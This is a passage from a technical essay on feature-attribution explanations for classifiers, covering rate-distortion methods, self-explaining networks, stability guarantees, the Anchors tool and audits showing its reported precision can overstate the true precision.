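Macdonald and colleagues tested both versions on a network for handwritten digits and on a much larger one for STL-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both versions marked an area at the top of a 6 that distinguishes it from a 0 or an 8. To compare methods, they ranked each image's features by relevance, started from a random image and restored the original values in that order. With a good ranking, the score should return to its original value quickly. Across 50 images from each dataset, the distortion fell fastest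 for rate-distortion explanation when only a few features had been restored. On the photographs, other methods had lower distortion after more of the image had been restored. The test somewhat favours rate-distortion explanation because it measures almost the same quantity that this method minimises, while the seven competing methods, including LIME and SHAP, were designed for other objectives.

### Small changes in score and large failure rates

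For a classifier that only outputs 0 or 1, distortion and precision are equivalent. Each failing completion adds ½ to the average and the others add 0, so the distortion is half the failure rate. A set is δ-sufficient exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2, which is 0.025 for δ = 0.95.

This no longer holds when the score can take values in between. Suppose a bank approves applications that score at least 0.5. If an application scores 0.51 and every completion scores 0.49, the distortion is 0.0002 and the precision is zero. If an application scores 1 and every completion scores 0.6, the distortion is 0.08, which is 400 times as large, but the precision is 1.

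A guarantee is still possible if the original score is well above the cut-off. Let *m* be the distance between them. A failing completion moves the score by at least *m* and so contributes at least *m*²/2 to the distortion, which gives

failure rate ≤ 2*D* / *m*².

With *m* = 0.4, a distortion of 0.004 guarantees a precision of 0.95. With *m* = 0.01, the distortion would have to be 0.0000025.

Even this bound does not apply to the experiments above, which had ten classes and measured only the raw score of the winning class. Suppose the network gives "dog" a score of 10 and "cat" a score of 8. If a completion leaves "dog" at 10 but raises "cat" to 12, the distortion is zero even though the decision changes. So the weights are best used to propose a set quickly, and its precision must be checked separately with random completions. That check takes 18,445 runs, which is practical even for a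 large network.

### Setting the total weight in advance

The penalty λ has no natural scale. The 2019 experiments set it to 0.5 for digits and 0.05 for photographs, after a search on one image from each dataset. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) instead minimises the distortion while limiting the total weight to at most *k*, similar to the earlier budget on the number of features.

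They use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for optimising under such limits. At each step, it computes how much the distortion would change with each weight. It then treats the distortion as linear and finds the target weights that would minimise it, which are 1 for the *k* features with the largest predicted reductions and 0 for the others. It moves the current weights part of the way to this target. Suppose *k* = 2, all five features have weight 0.4, and features 1 and 3 look most useful. The target is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and moving halfway gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2). The total is still 2, because a point between two allowed points is also allowed.

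Explanations for one budget did well at that budget and worse at others. Averaging the weights from several budgets gave a better overall ranking, since features that appear at many budgets rank near the top. For the photographs, Macdonald and colleagues averaged 15 budgets between 2,000 and 50,000 of the 150,528 inputs. The averaged ranking beat the 2019 version throughout the ranking test. They also tracked how often the network classified the partly restored images correctly, which is closer to precision than distortion is. This rate also rose quickly.

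A third version optimises the ranking directly and did best on the digits. It needs a table with an entry for every pair of feature and position in the ranking, about 615,000 entries for a digit but almost 23 billion for a photograph, so it was not run on the photographs. The budgeted version reaches an accurate result in a few steps, which take seconds. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to classifying audio and estimating radio signal maps.

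### Training a network to give its own reasons

All these methods explain a network that already exists. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) instead train the network to output a sufficient set along with its decision. A second output gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the set consists of the features whose number is at least 0.5.

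During training, each input passes through the network twice. The first pass produces a decision and a set. The program then keeps the features in the set, fills in the others and runs the network again. The training loss is

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *a* · *L*(faithfulness) + *b* · *L*(size).

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for a wrong label. The faithfulness loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to its original decision on the second pass. This loss is 0.22 for *p* = 0.8 and 0.69 for *p* = 0.5. The size loss is the sum of the numbers in the second output. For images, Bassan and colleagues set *a* to 1 and tuned only *b*.

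How the free features are filled in determines what kind of sufficiency the network learns. Random values correspond to the probabilistic requirement. The features can also be set to a fixed value, such as black or a special mask token, or changed by an adversarial attack that looks for small changes that flip the decision. An attack can miss a flip that exists, so this last option is weaker than a certified strict reason.

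The table gives the results for digits, two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), film reviews (IMDB) and pairs of sentences whose logical relation the network must classify (SNLI). Faithfulness is the share of test inputs for which the set stayed sufficient when the other features were filled in as stated. The accuracy column compares the network with one trained in the standard way.

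| Task | Free features | Size of the set | Faithfulness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | random | 0.65% | 99.1% | +0.36% |
| Digits | attacked | 1.42% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| Digits | black | 23.7% | 96.5% | −1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | attacked | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | attacked | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| IMDB | random | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87% |
| IMDB | mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
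| SNLI | random | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61% |
| SNLI | mask token | 39% | 95.9% | −0.32% |

Producing a set takes about a millisecond for text and less for images. SIS, an earlier tool that searches for sufficient subsets of an ordinary network's input, took 15 to 23 seconds per text. Its sets were shorter, at 23% of a review and 13% of a sentence pair, but their faithfulness under random completions was only 89% and 45%. However, training with the new method takes twice as much computation, or more when it includes attacks. The method also can't explain a network already in use, only its retrained replacement.

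The high faithfulness can't come from empty sets. Random completions of the empty set don't depend on the input, so on average they match the decision at most as often as the most common decision occurs, which is about one time in nine for digits and one in two for reviews. But the faithfulness figures are averages over inputs, so some individual sets may be far less precise.

The digit result is surprisingly good, since 0.65% of an image is about five pixels and no person could recognise a digit from five pixels surrounded by random noise. One possible explanation, which the loss does not rule out, is that the network learns a code. Because it chooses which pixels to keep, it could keep one group of black pixels for every 3 and another for every 8, and learn to recognise each group on the second pass. Such a set would be sufficient by definition, but it would tell a reader little about the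 shape of the digit.

For text with random completions, the sets contain about half of the film review, which is too long to be much use. Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words are harder to withstand than mask tokens because they can push the decision the other way. The size penalty may also have been too weak. In a separate test on digits, the sets settled at 50% of the input when the penalty was close to zero, because the second output then barely changed from its random starting point. The text sets are close to that size, at 49.7% and 53.7%, so the same thing may have happened here. A stronger penalty would probably make the sets shorter but somewhat less faithful.

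### Revealing more of the input

Tools such as LIME and SHAP score every feature, and many users want to know whether they can trust the top-scoring ones. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, test this by blanking out everything except the selected features and then revealing more of the original input. An explanation is *stable* if revealing any additional features never changes the decision. It is *incrementally stable with radius r* if revealing up to *r* additional features never changes the decision.

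Stability resembles sufficiency, but each free feature can only keep its original value or be blank. Suppose the three-bit classifier from earlier, which returns 0 when exactly two bits are 1, is given the input 111. If we select the first bit and use 0 as the blank, the masked input is 100, and the classifier returns 1. Revealing one more bit gives 110 or 101, for which it returns 0, and revealing both gives 111, for which it returns 1. The decision therefore stays the same in two of the four cases, or one half, which is also the first bit's precision under uniform completions.

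For a photograph, the two tests can differ greatly. A stable explanation still holds when more of the same photograph is revealed, but it may fail when another photograph fills the free area. With a small radius, the stability test also leaves nearly all of the free area blank.

Checking every combination of revealed features is infeasible, so Xue and colleagues modify the classifier. The modified version averages the scores over many copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability *p*. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, so no class score can move by more than *p*. The gap between the top two classes then shrinks by at most 2*p* per revealed feature, and the decision is safe for a radius of

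gap / (2*p*).

With *p* = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, the radius is 2.4, so adding any two features does not change the decision. Because the gap is at most 1, *p* must be at most 1/2 to guarantee this for even one added feature, and *p* = 1/8 can guarantee it for at most four. Xue and colleagues generate the masks from a single random number with 64 possible values, so they can compute the average exactly with 64 runs of the network.

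This guarantee has no failure rate, but it applies to the modified classifier, which loses accuracy as *p* falls. In tests on ImageNet photographs and tweets, the loss was largest for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and smaller for two transformers, Vision Transformer and the text model RoBERTa. The certified radii also seem very conservative, since attacks on 250 photographs often failed to change the decision until they had revealed up to half of the image.

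### Stability with a tolerated failure rate

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, relax stability as δ relaxes a strict reason. Their *stability rate* is the fraction of sets of up to *r* additional features that can be revealed without changing the decision. It applies to the original classifier and is easy to estimate by sampling. In one of their examples, the patches LIME selected from a photograph were enough for the network to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but revealing three more changed the decision to "coral reef". The explanation is therefore not strictly stable at *r* = 3, although its stability rate could still be high.

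Each estimate used 150 samples, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 0.1 with probability 0.9. This is enough to compare explanation tools over thousands of inputs, but not to distinguish a rate of 0.95 from one of 0.87 for a single image. There is also a sampling certificate for strict stability, which requires that no sampled case changes the decision. With 150 samples, it shows with 90% confidence that at most about 1.5% of cases change the decision, which is a useful bound but not strict stability.

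The experiments covered 2,000 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 tweets. Each explanation was the top quarter of the features, or 49 patches for a photograph. On the image networks, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by two gradient-based tools, and all four did better than a random selection. The differences were much smaller on RoBERTa, so stability gives little reason to prefer one tool over another there.

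The largest radius shown, 100 patches, is nearly the same as no limit, because most combinations of the 147 free patches contain about half of them, so a typical sample reveals around 74. The stability rate at this radius is therefore almost exactly the precision when each free patch is original or blank with equal probability. A typical sample shows well over half of the original photograph, and a good network may recognise it whichever patches the explanation selected. Comparing the rate with that of a random selection is thus more informative than the rate alone.

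Unlike precision, the stability rate compares each decision with the one for the masked input, which may not be the original decision. If a network classifies the full image as a turtle, but classifies it as a reef when given only the selected patches and still does so after a few more are added, the explanation is stable but explains the wrong decision. Anyone who reports a stability rate should also check that the selected features alone give the original class.

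Jin and colleagues found that mild averaging, with *p* of at least one half, often raises the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. They caution that the certified rates depend on the choice of the top quarter of features and on the masking method, and that a statistical guarantee may not be enough when an adversary picks the revealed features.

### Language models

The text networks above sort short texts into a few classes. As of late 2026, little work seems to apply probabilistic sufficient reasons to large generative language models, and the closest studies address somewhat different questions.

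*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures how much recent text a language model needs to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. It looks for the shortest stretch of text immediately before the token from which the model predicts it correctly, with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. It removes all earlier text rather than replacing it with random completions, so a stretch that is enough by itself could fail after a different beginning. For example, "The capital of France is" normally leads to "Paris", but perhaps not in a story where the French government has just moved to Lyon.

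*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) has language models use tools to look for the smallest sufficient reasons for another system's decisions. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 found the exact answer in 58% of cases. Adding one sentence that told it to remove any feature whose removal doesn't change the decision raised this to 75%. The same instruction, which amounts to the deletion procedure, raised Flash-Lite from 16% to 43% but made almost no difference to Sonnet 5, which stayed at about 50%.

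The definition can be applied to a language model if the choice of the next token counts as the decision. But one deletion pass over a prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 53 million runs at the accuracy used above. If the prompt has 20 sentences, treating each as one feature reduces this to about 670,000. Filling in the free text is a harder problem. Random tokens produce gibberish, and if a second language model writes the completions, the precision depends on both models.

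## Using Anchors and testing its rules

Anchors is a widely used tool for finding short, nearly sufficient reasons. It only needs to run the classifier, so it works for almost any model of tables, texts or images. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to overcome a weakness of LIME, their earlier tool, which gives each feature a weight. If LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in one review, a reader can't tell in which other reviews "not" has the same effect. Anchors instead returns an if-then rule, called an *anchor*, such as "if a review contains both 'not' and 'bad', the classifier almost always classifies it as positive".

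The idea goes back to *Nothing Else Matters*, a short paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) asked how often people think they can predict a model's behaviour, how often they are right, and how much effort it takes. The first two questions became the two numbers given with every anchor, its *coverage* (the share of inputs to which the rule applies) and its *precision*. For one restaurant review, the anchor is the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12, so 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words.

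### Growing a rule from nothing

Deletion starts with all the features and removes them. Anchors starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds conditions:

1. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that is true of the input, in every possible way.
2. Discard extensions whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far. Adding conditions never raises coverage, so these can't lead to a better anchor.
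3. Estimate the precision of the remaining candidates by sampling, and keep the ten best.
4. Of the rules that reach the threshold, which is 0.95 by default, remember the one with the highest coverage.
5. Repeat until no candidates are left.

Keeping several rules at once is known as beam search. A search that kept only one rule could never undo a bad choice.

In the first loan example, the applicant had two strict reasons, {guarantor} and {income, record}. Suppose one applicant in ten has a guarantor, while six in ten have both a steady income and a clean record. In the first round, {guarantor} passes with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.1, and neither other condition passes alone. In the second round, the search discards every extension of {guarantor} but tests {income, record}, which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.6. Anchors returns this longer rule because it applies to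 more people.

A round can have a hundred or more candidates, and sampling each of them thousands of times would waste most of the runs on clearly poor ones. Anchors therefore uses KL-LUCB, an algorithm for the *multi-armed bandit* problem of finding the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. Each candidate is a machine, and a play wins when a random completion receives the original decision.

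KL-LUCB maintains a lower and an upper confidence bound on each candidate's precision. To find the best candidate, it repeatedly samples two: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is at most ε above the first's lower bound. With probability 1 − β, the chosen candidate's precision is then within ε of the best in that round. Ribeiro and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and β to 0.05. (They write δ for β and τ for the threshold.) A similar procedure picks the best ten candidates.

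Before accepting a rule as an anchor, the program samples until the lower bound on the rule's precision is above the threshold or the upper bound is below it. The bounds come from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability fits data produced by another, and they are much tighter than Hoeffding's when the precision is near 1. In a simplified version, if all *N* sampled completions agree, the lower bound is β^(1/*N*). At β = 0.05, 59 agreeing completions raise it above 0.95, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 600. The real bounds are somewhat wider because they must hold throughout the search. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

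### Where the completions come from

For tables, Anchors keeps the features in the rule fixed and copies all the others from one random row of a dataset. The free features stay correlated with each other but not with the fixed ones. In the earlier contract example, {contract} gets a precision of only 0.70, as it did with independent draws, so Anchors doesn't wrongly accept it as a reason. But Anchors may combine a fixed "husband" with the other features of an unmarried person.

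According to the documentation of Alibi, an open-source library that includes Anchors, the program first sorts the values of numerical features into ranges, so a condition might be "age between 28 and 37". Even a rule that includes every feature then lets these values vary within their ranges, and may therefore fall short of the precision threshold. If no rule passes, Alibi returns the failing rule with the highest coverage, so users should always check the reported precision.

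For text, the 2018 paper replaces free words with random words of the same grammatical type, choosing similar words more often. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that the official code instead replaces each free word, with probability one half, with the placeholder "UNK" by default, and doesn't offer the 2018 paper's method. Alibi offers both methods, and a third in which a language model fills the gaps.

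For images, the program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, keeps the patches in the rule and covers the rest with another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a "beagle" decision this way and found that the network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the dog's features appeared on a human body or under water. They acknowledge that these composite pictures are quite unrealistic and that the resulting explanations can't be used to compare images.

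### How an anchor differs from a δ-sufficient reason

Both definitions require the same thing of the precision, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | δ-sufficient reason | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision required | at least δ | at least the threshold, 0.95 by default |
| What is fixed | the exact values of some features | conditions, such as a value, a range or the presence of a word |
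| Completion distribution | chosen by the user, often uniform | random rows, replaced words or covered patches |
| Preferred solution | fewest features | highest coverage |
| Guarantee on precision | exact, or within a stated estimation error | true with probability 1 − β, under the tool's own distribution |
| Guarantee on minimality | depends on the algorithm | none |

Short rules usually have high coverage, so the two preferences often lead to the same rule. They lead to different rules when a short rule contains a rare condition, as with the guarantor. The default text version looks for the shortest rule instead of using coverage, which takes a lot of computation.

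The search is not guaranteed to find the shortest rule or the one with the highest coverage. The guarantee for each round applies only to that round's candidates, which depend on the rules that survived earlier rounds. The program also does not check at the end whether it could drop a condition. By contrast, the integer-programming method of Koriche and colleagues compares all explanations within a size limit, though it optimises a substitute for precision.

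Anchors can also be very long. In one case from the 2018 paper, the classifier gave a probability of only 0.57 that a person earned more than $50,000, and the anchor included nine of the twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful for such borderline decisions. An anchor can instead be empty if the classifier makes the same decision for nearly every completion. Alibi's documentation describes this as typical of very imbalanced datasets.

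More fundamentally, a precision below 1 limits what someone can infer about the classifier. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) calls an explanation informative if it can rule out some way of labelling a random sample of inputs that was still possible after seeing the decision alone. The paper proves that anchors with a precision below 1 are not informative if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. Such a tree can put any finite number of inputs into tiny leaves of their own and give them arbitrary labels, while the anchor keeps its stated precision. Anchors become informative if the tree's depth is limited or the precision is exactly 1.

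A precision of 0.97 is still useful. It doesn't guarantee the decision for any particular input, but if the rule applies to a new input drawn at random from the same distribution, the classifier will make the original decision with probability 0.97. How useful this is depends on how relevant the distribution is.

### Anchors on text

Lopardo and colleagues analysed the default text version mathematically. To make the analysis possible, they replaced the beam search with an exhaustive search, which checks every set of words, keeps the shortest sets that pass and picks the most precise of these. They assumed that the classifier uses only how often each word occurs and gives rarer words more weight, so replacing a word with "UNK" is the same as deleting it.

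In one of their examples, a classifier returns "positive" if a review contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly returns both words. If "very" occurs *m* times and the rule fixes only "good", the decision changes only when the program deletes every "very", which has probability 2^(−*m*). The precision of {good} is therefore 1 − 2^(−*m*), or 0.938 for four occurrences and 0.969 for five. With five occurrences, Anchors drops "very" from the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official implementation 100 times in each case and saw this happen, with some variation between runs.

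By the definition, {good} is a valid explanation of the longer review. But a reader would probably conclude that "very" doesn't matter, even though the classifier requires it.

The results for linear classifiers are more reassuring. The exhaustive version picks words in order of how much a single occurrence adds to the score, starting with the largest, until the precision is high enough. This is essentially the ranking that Subercaseaux and colleagues use for linear models. The exhaustive version never includes a word that the classifier ignores, although the official implementation sometimes does.

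To test how well this describes the real tool, Lopardo and colleagues trained a logistic model on each of three review collections and compared the anchors with the top-ranked words. They measured the overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of words in either set. This overlap averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews. For reviews the model classified with confidence below 0.75, it rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59, respectively.

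Overlap is low for confident predictions because of how the program creates completions. A typical completion keeps half of the free words, and the classifier usually still labels a clearly positive review as positive with half its words missing. Many rules therefore pass, and the official implementation picks among them more or less at random. Running Anchors twice on an easy review may therefore give two different explanations, both valid.

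For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues replaced the linear weights with the network's gradient, which measures how much the score changes with each word. The overlap with anchors averaged between 0.45 and 0.76 over networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, and between 0.68 and 0.83 for low-confidence reviews. They suggest that ranking words by gradient could be a faster substitute for Anchors when the gradient is available.

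Several later variants change other parts of the method. Lopardo and colleagues mention two of them. A 2020 method by Delaunay and co-authors chooses better ranges for numerical features and lets text rules include the absence of a word, and a 2022 method by Amoukou and Brunel needs no ranges and also explains numerical predictions. *MAnchors* (2025) aims to make Anchors faster by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

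### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. Their 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student worked with two tables, one about income and one about released prisoners who might be rearrested, using LIME for one and Anchors for the other. They first looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its decisions for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second.

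The participants also predicted how a question-answering model would respond to 20 questions about each of two pictures, before and after seeing explanations. In all the tasks, they could answer "I don't know", and the researchers asked them to predict only when they were very confident. Precision in the table is the share of these predictions that were right.

| Task | Explanations seen | Precision, LIME | Precision, Anchors | Cases answered, LIME | Cases answered, Anchors | Seconds per case, LIME | Seconds per case, Anchors |
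|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68.3% | 100% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Income | 2 | 89.9% | 87.4% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 37.8 | 10.5 |
| Rearrest | 1 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Rearrest | 2 | 72.9% | 95.8% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 24.4 | 19.2 |
| Picture 1 | 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | 1 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

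With anchors, people were faster in every task and usually more precise. Without explanations, their precision ranged from 54.8% on income to 83.1% on rearrest. In a poll, 21 of the 26 participants preferred anchors.

But people using Anchors also answered far fewer questions. Multiplying precision by the share of cases answered gives roughly the share of all cases that people predicted correctly. After one explanation on the income data, that share was 61% with LIME and 43% with Anchors, and it was higher with LIME in all six comparisons. Anchors led to fewer wrong answers in all six, though the difference was small in two. The main benefit of a rule seems to be that it makes clear when not to guess, which matters most where a wrong prediction is worse than none.

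The study was also small. If the groups were equal in size, 13 people used each tool on each table, so the 97.8% on the rearrest data comes from about 32 answers.

### What the audits found

The 2018 paper also tested the rules on rows that neither the classifier nor Anchors had seen. Across three types of classifier and three datasets (recidivism, lending, and adult, which contains the income data), the average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, so the rules were about as precise as the threshold requires. The average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, although ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half of the cases for one of the recidivism models.

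Narodytska and colleagues used the same three datasets but got much less favourable results. They trained small binarized networks, ran Anchors on 300 random inputs from each dataset, and used approximate model counting to measure the precision over all combinations of feature values. They then repeated the count using only completions that differ from the input in at most half of the free features.

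| Dataset | Average gap, all completions | Average gap, near the input |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The gap is the difference between the precision Anchors reported, which averaged about 0.99, and the precision found by counting. On the adult dataset, the true share of completions that agreed was therefore only about 0.65. The restriction to nearby completions is mild, since at least half of all completions satisfy it when the features are yes-or-no.

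Izza and colleagues tested Anchors on decision trees, where they could compute the precision exactly. They ran it at the default threshold of 0.95, once with the training data and once with uniformly drawn data, and measured the precision under uniform completions both times. "Off the path" is the average share of the rule's features that the tree doesn't test on its way to the decision for that input.

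| Dataset (features) | Length, training data | Off the path | Precision | Length, uniform data | Off the path | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 7.0 | 26.8% | 76.8% | 10.0 | 29.4% | 93.7% |
| dermatology (34) | 4.8 | 58.1% | 32.9% | 13.1 | 43.2% | 87.2% |
| kr-vs-kp (36) | 7.9 | 44.8% | 69.4% | 3.6 | 16.6% | 97.3% |
| letter (16) | 13.2 | 43.1% | 71.3% | 13.7 | 47.3% | 66.3% |
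| soybean (35) | 8.6 | 55.4% | 33.6% | 19.2 | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| spambase (57) | 6.3 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 28.0 | 86.2% | 65.3% |
| texture (40) | 16.5 | 80.6% | 32.2% | 17.5 | 84.4% | 31.6% |

Only one of the 14 averages reaches 95%. Deletion met the threshold on the same trees with an average of 3.8 to 8.0 features. Anchors was also slow on some trees, averaging 14 minutes per explanation on spambase with uniform data.

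Including a feature off the path isn't necessarily a mistake, because it can raise the rule's precision. If the rule leaves some features on the path free, completions can take other branches, where the tree may test the added feature. But fixing all the features on the path is enough to reach a precision of 1, so a rule never needs other features for that.

A third audit, *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019), used a stricter standard. A solver searched for any input that satisfies the rule but receives a different decision. The classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees.

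| Dataset (features) | Rules with a counterexample | Valid, but with unnecessary features | Valid and subset-minimal | Average length of the anchor | Average length after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (12) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| lending (9) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| recidivism (15) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| compas (11) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
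| german (21) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures show that an anchor is rarely a strict reason. They don't show that Anchors overstated its precision, because a rule with a precision of 0.999 would count as a failure here even though it meets the threshold of 0.95. The lending data was an exception for the boosted trees, where nearly all the anchors were strict reasons. For the binarized network on the same data, the average precision was about 0.86, so the reliability of Anchors seems to depend on the classifier as well as the data.

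Ignatiev and colleagues also give a small example in which the rule's precision is easy to calculate. A model classifies animals into seven groups, and Anchors uses four features (hair, milk, teeth and fins) to explain why the model classified a pit viper as a reptile. But a toad matches the viper on all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian.

The model doesn't use hair or teeth. With milk and fins fixed, its published scores classify an animal as a reptile only if it has no feathers, does not have six legs, has a backbone, and either has a tail or is venomous. If each of these five features is an independent fair coin flip, the probability of a reptile classification is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/32, so the rule's precision is about 9%. Most of the failures are impossible animals, such as feathered ones with six legs, but the rule also fails on the toad, which is a real animal.

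### Why a measured precision can be lower than the reported one

Sampling error, the simplest explanation, can't account for the largest gaps. It can make a precision of 0.90 look like 0.95, but it can't plausibly make 0.65 look like 0.99. In the simplified version above, a rule passes once 59 completions in a row agree. A rule with a true precision of 0.65 has about a one in 100 billion chance of passing. At 0.90 the chance is about one in 500, so a search that tests hundreds of rules may well find one that passes by luck.

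Lopardo and colleagues derived a bound on this kind of chance error for the exhaustive version. For a 20-word review, which has about a million sets, the bound requires about 88,000 completions per set to ensure with 95% probability that every estimate is within 0.01 of the truth. Estimating just one set with the same accuracy and probability would take 18,445 completions.

Different completion distributions probably caused much of the gap that Narodytska and colleagues found. Anchors took its free values from real rows, while the model counter weighted every combination equally. The good results on unseen rows also support this explanation, although they come from different classifiers. So does the test by Wang and colleagues described earlier, in which anchors for census data had a precision of 0.98 under a distribution learned from the data.

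The decision tree audit came closest to a controlled comparison, because it changed only the data given to Anchors. Uniform data raised average precision considerably on adult, dermatology, kr-vs-kp and soybean, so a mismatch between distributions explains part of the shortfall on those four datasets. Precision hardly changed on spambase and texture, and it fell slightly on letter. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* notes that Anchors can generate samples from outside the distribution it receives, so the distributions may not match perfectly even with uniform data.

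On texture, the search itself must have gone wrong. The path to the decision averages 6.6 tests, and fixing the features they use gives a precision of 100% under every distribution. Anchors returned rules with about 17 features, only about three of them on the path, and a precision of about 32%. Sorting values into ranges may be part of the cause, since a range can include values on both sides of a cut-off in the tree. Letter, spambase and texture, where uniform data didn't help, all have numerical features.

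Beam search can also fail without numerical features, as in the earlier case where a decision depends only on whether two features are equal. No single condition raises the precision in that case, so with 30 yes-or-no features, the ten that survive the first round are chosen by chance. The probability that neither relevant feature is among them is (20 × 19)/(30 × 29), or 44%, and in that case the rule will contain at least one useless condition.

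None of the audits isolates sampling error, which would require retesting each anchor on new completions from Anchors' own distribution. The decision tree audit also doesn't report the precision that Anchors estimated, so Anchors may have already scored some of the worst rules below the threshold.

### Testing an anchor again

Users can do the missing test themselves, because it only requires running the classifier:

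1. Write down the rule, the decision, the threshold and the completion distribution that the quoted precision will refer to.
2. Draw 1,000 new completions from that distribution. If a condition is a range, let the feature vary within it.
3. Run the classifier and count the failures. For a threshold of 0.95, accept the rule if there are at most 38.
4. Do the same with 1,000 new completions from Anchors' own distribution.
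5. Test the empty rule as well, to see how much the conditions add.
6. Remove each condition in turn and test what remains. If a shorter rule passes, continue with that one, and test the final rule once more on completions that no earlier step has used.

The limit of 38 comes from the binomial distribution. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 has 50 failures on average, and has 38 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A rule with a precision of 0.97 passes about 94% of the time, but one with 0.96 passes only about 40% of the time, so borderline rules need more completions. Fixing the number of completions in advance matters because someone who keeps sampling until a rule passes will eventually accept some bad rules.

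| Anchors' own distribution | Distribution to be quoted | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | No problem with the precision |
| Passes | Fails | The distributions differ |
| Fails | Passes or fails | Sampling error, or a search that found no passing rule; the precision that Anchors reported shows which |

On the earlier loan form, the same 1% of applicants have the code 999 in all ten fields. Anchors takes the free fields together from a random row, so the rule {guarantor} has about 10 failures in 1,000 and passes. If the user draws each field independently, the rule has about 96 and does not pass. Anchors made no error here, and the user has to decide which kind of applicant the percentage should describe.

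If a rule fails under the distribution that matters, Ignatiev and colleagues' method can repair it. The method uses the usual deletion procedure but tries deleting the features outside the anchor first, so the result tends to stay close to the original rule. For the pit viper, it kept milk and fins and replaced hair and teeth with feathers, backbone, legs and tail. Repairs took between 0.1 and 8 seconds on average. Their version returns a strict reason, but the same deletion order also works with the precision checks used for δ-sufficient reasons.

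## What is lost without a logical guarantee, and when that matters

A strict reason has no exceptions, so a reader can safely apply it to a new case, compare it with the reasons for other decisions, or add further facts to it. Each of these steps can go wrong when δ is below 1, because even a rule that passes a careful retest has exceptions.

### The exceptions that remain

A set that leaves 20 yes-or-no features free has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 completions, and a threshold of δ = 0.99 allows up to 10,485 of them to receive a different decision. Raising δ lowers this limit, but the limit reaches zero only when δ is above 1 − 1/2²⁰, or about 0.999999, which makes the requirement the same as for a strict reason. With 100 free features, even a threshold of 0.999999 allows about 10²⁴ exceptions.

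The failure rate is an average, so it doesn't show where the exceptions are. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a steady income except women with a particular combination of six other yes-or-no entries. With 20 features free, one completion in 2⁷ describes such a woman, so 8,192 completions fail and {income} has a precision of 0.992. This meets the threshold of δ = 0.99, even though the bank declines every woman with that combination.

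A man with the same six entries gets the loan, and his explanation, {income}, doesn't mention gender. If {income} were a strict reason, it would guarantee that the bank would also have approved him as a woman. A 0.99-sufficient reason doesn't guarantee this, and in this case the bank would have rejected him as a woman. Drawing completions from real applicants doesn't solve the problem, because a reason can meet δ = 0.99 even if the classifier makes a different decision for every member of a group that makes up 1% of the applicants who match it.

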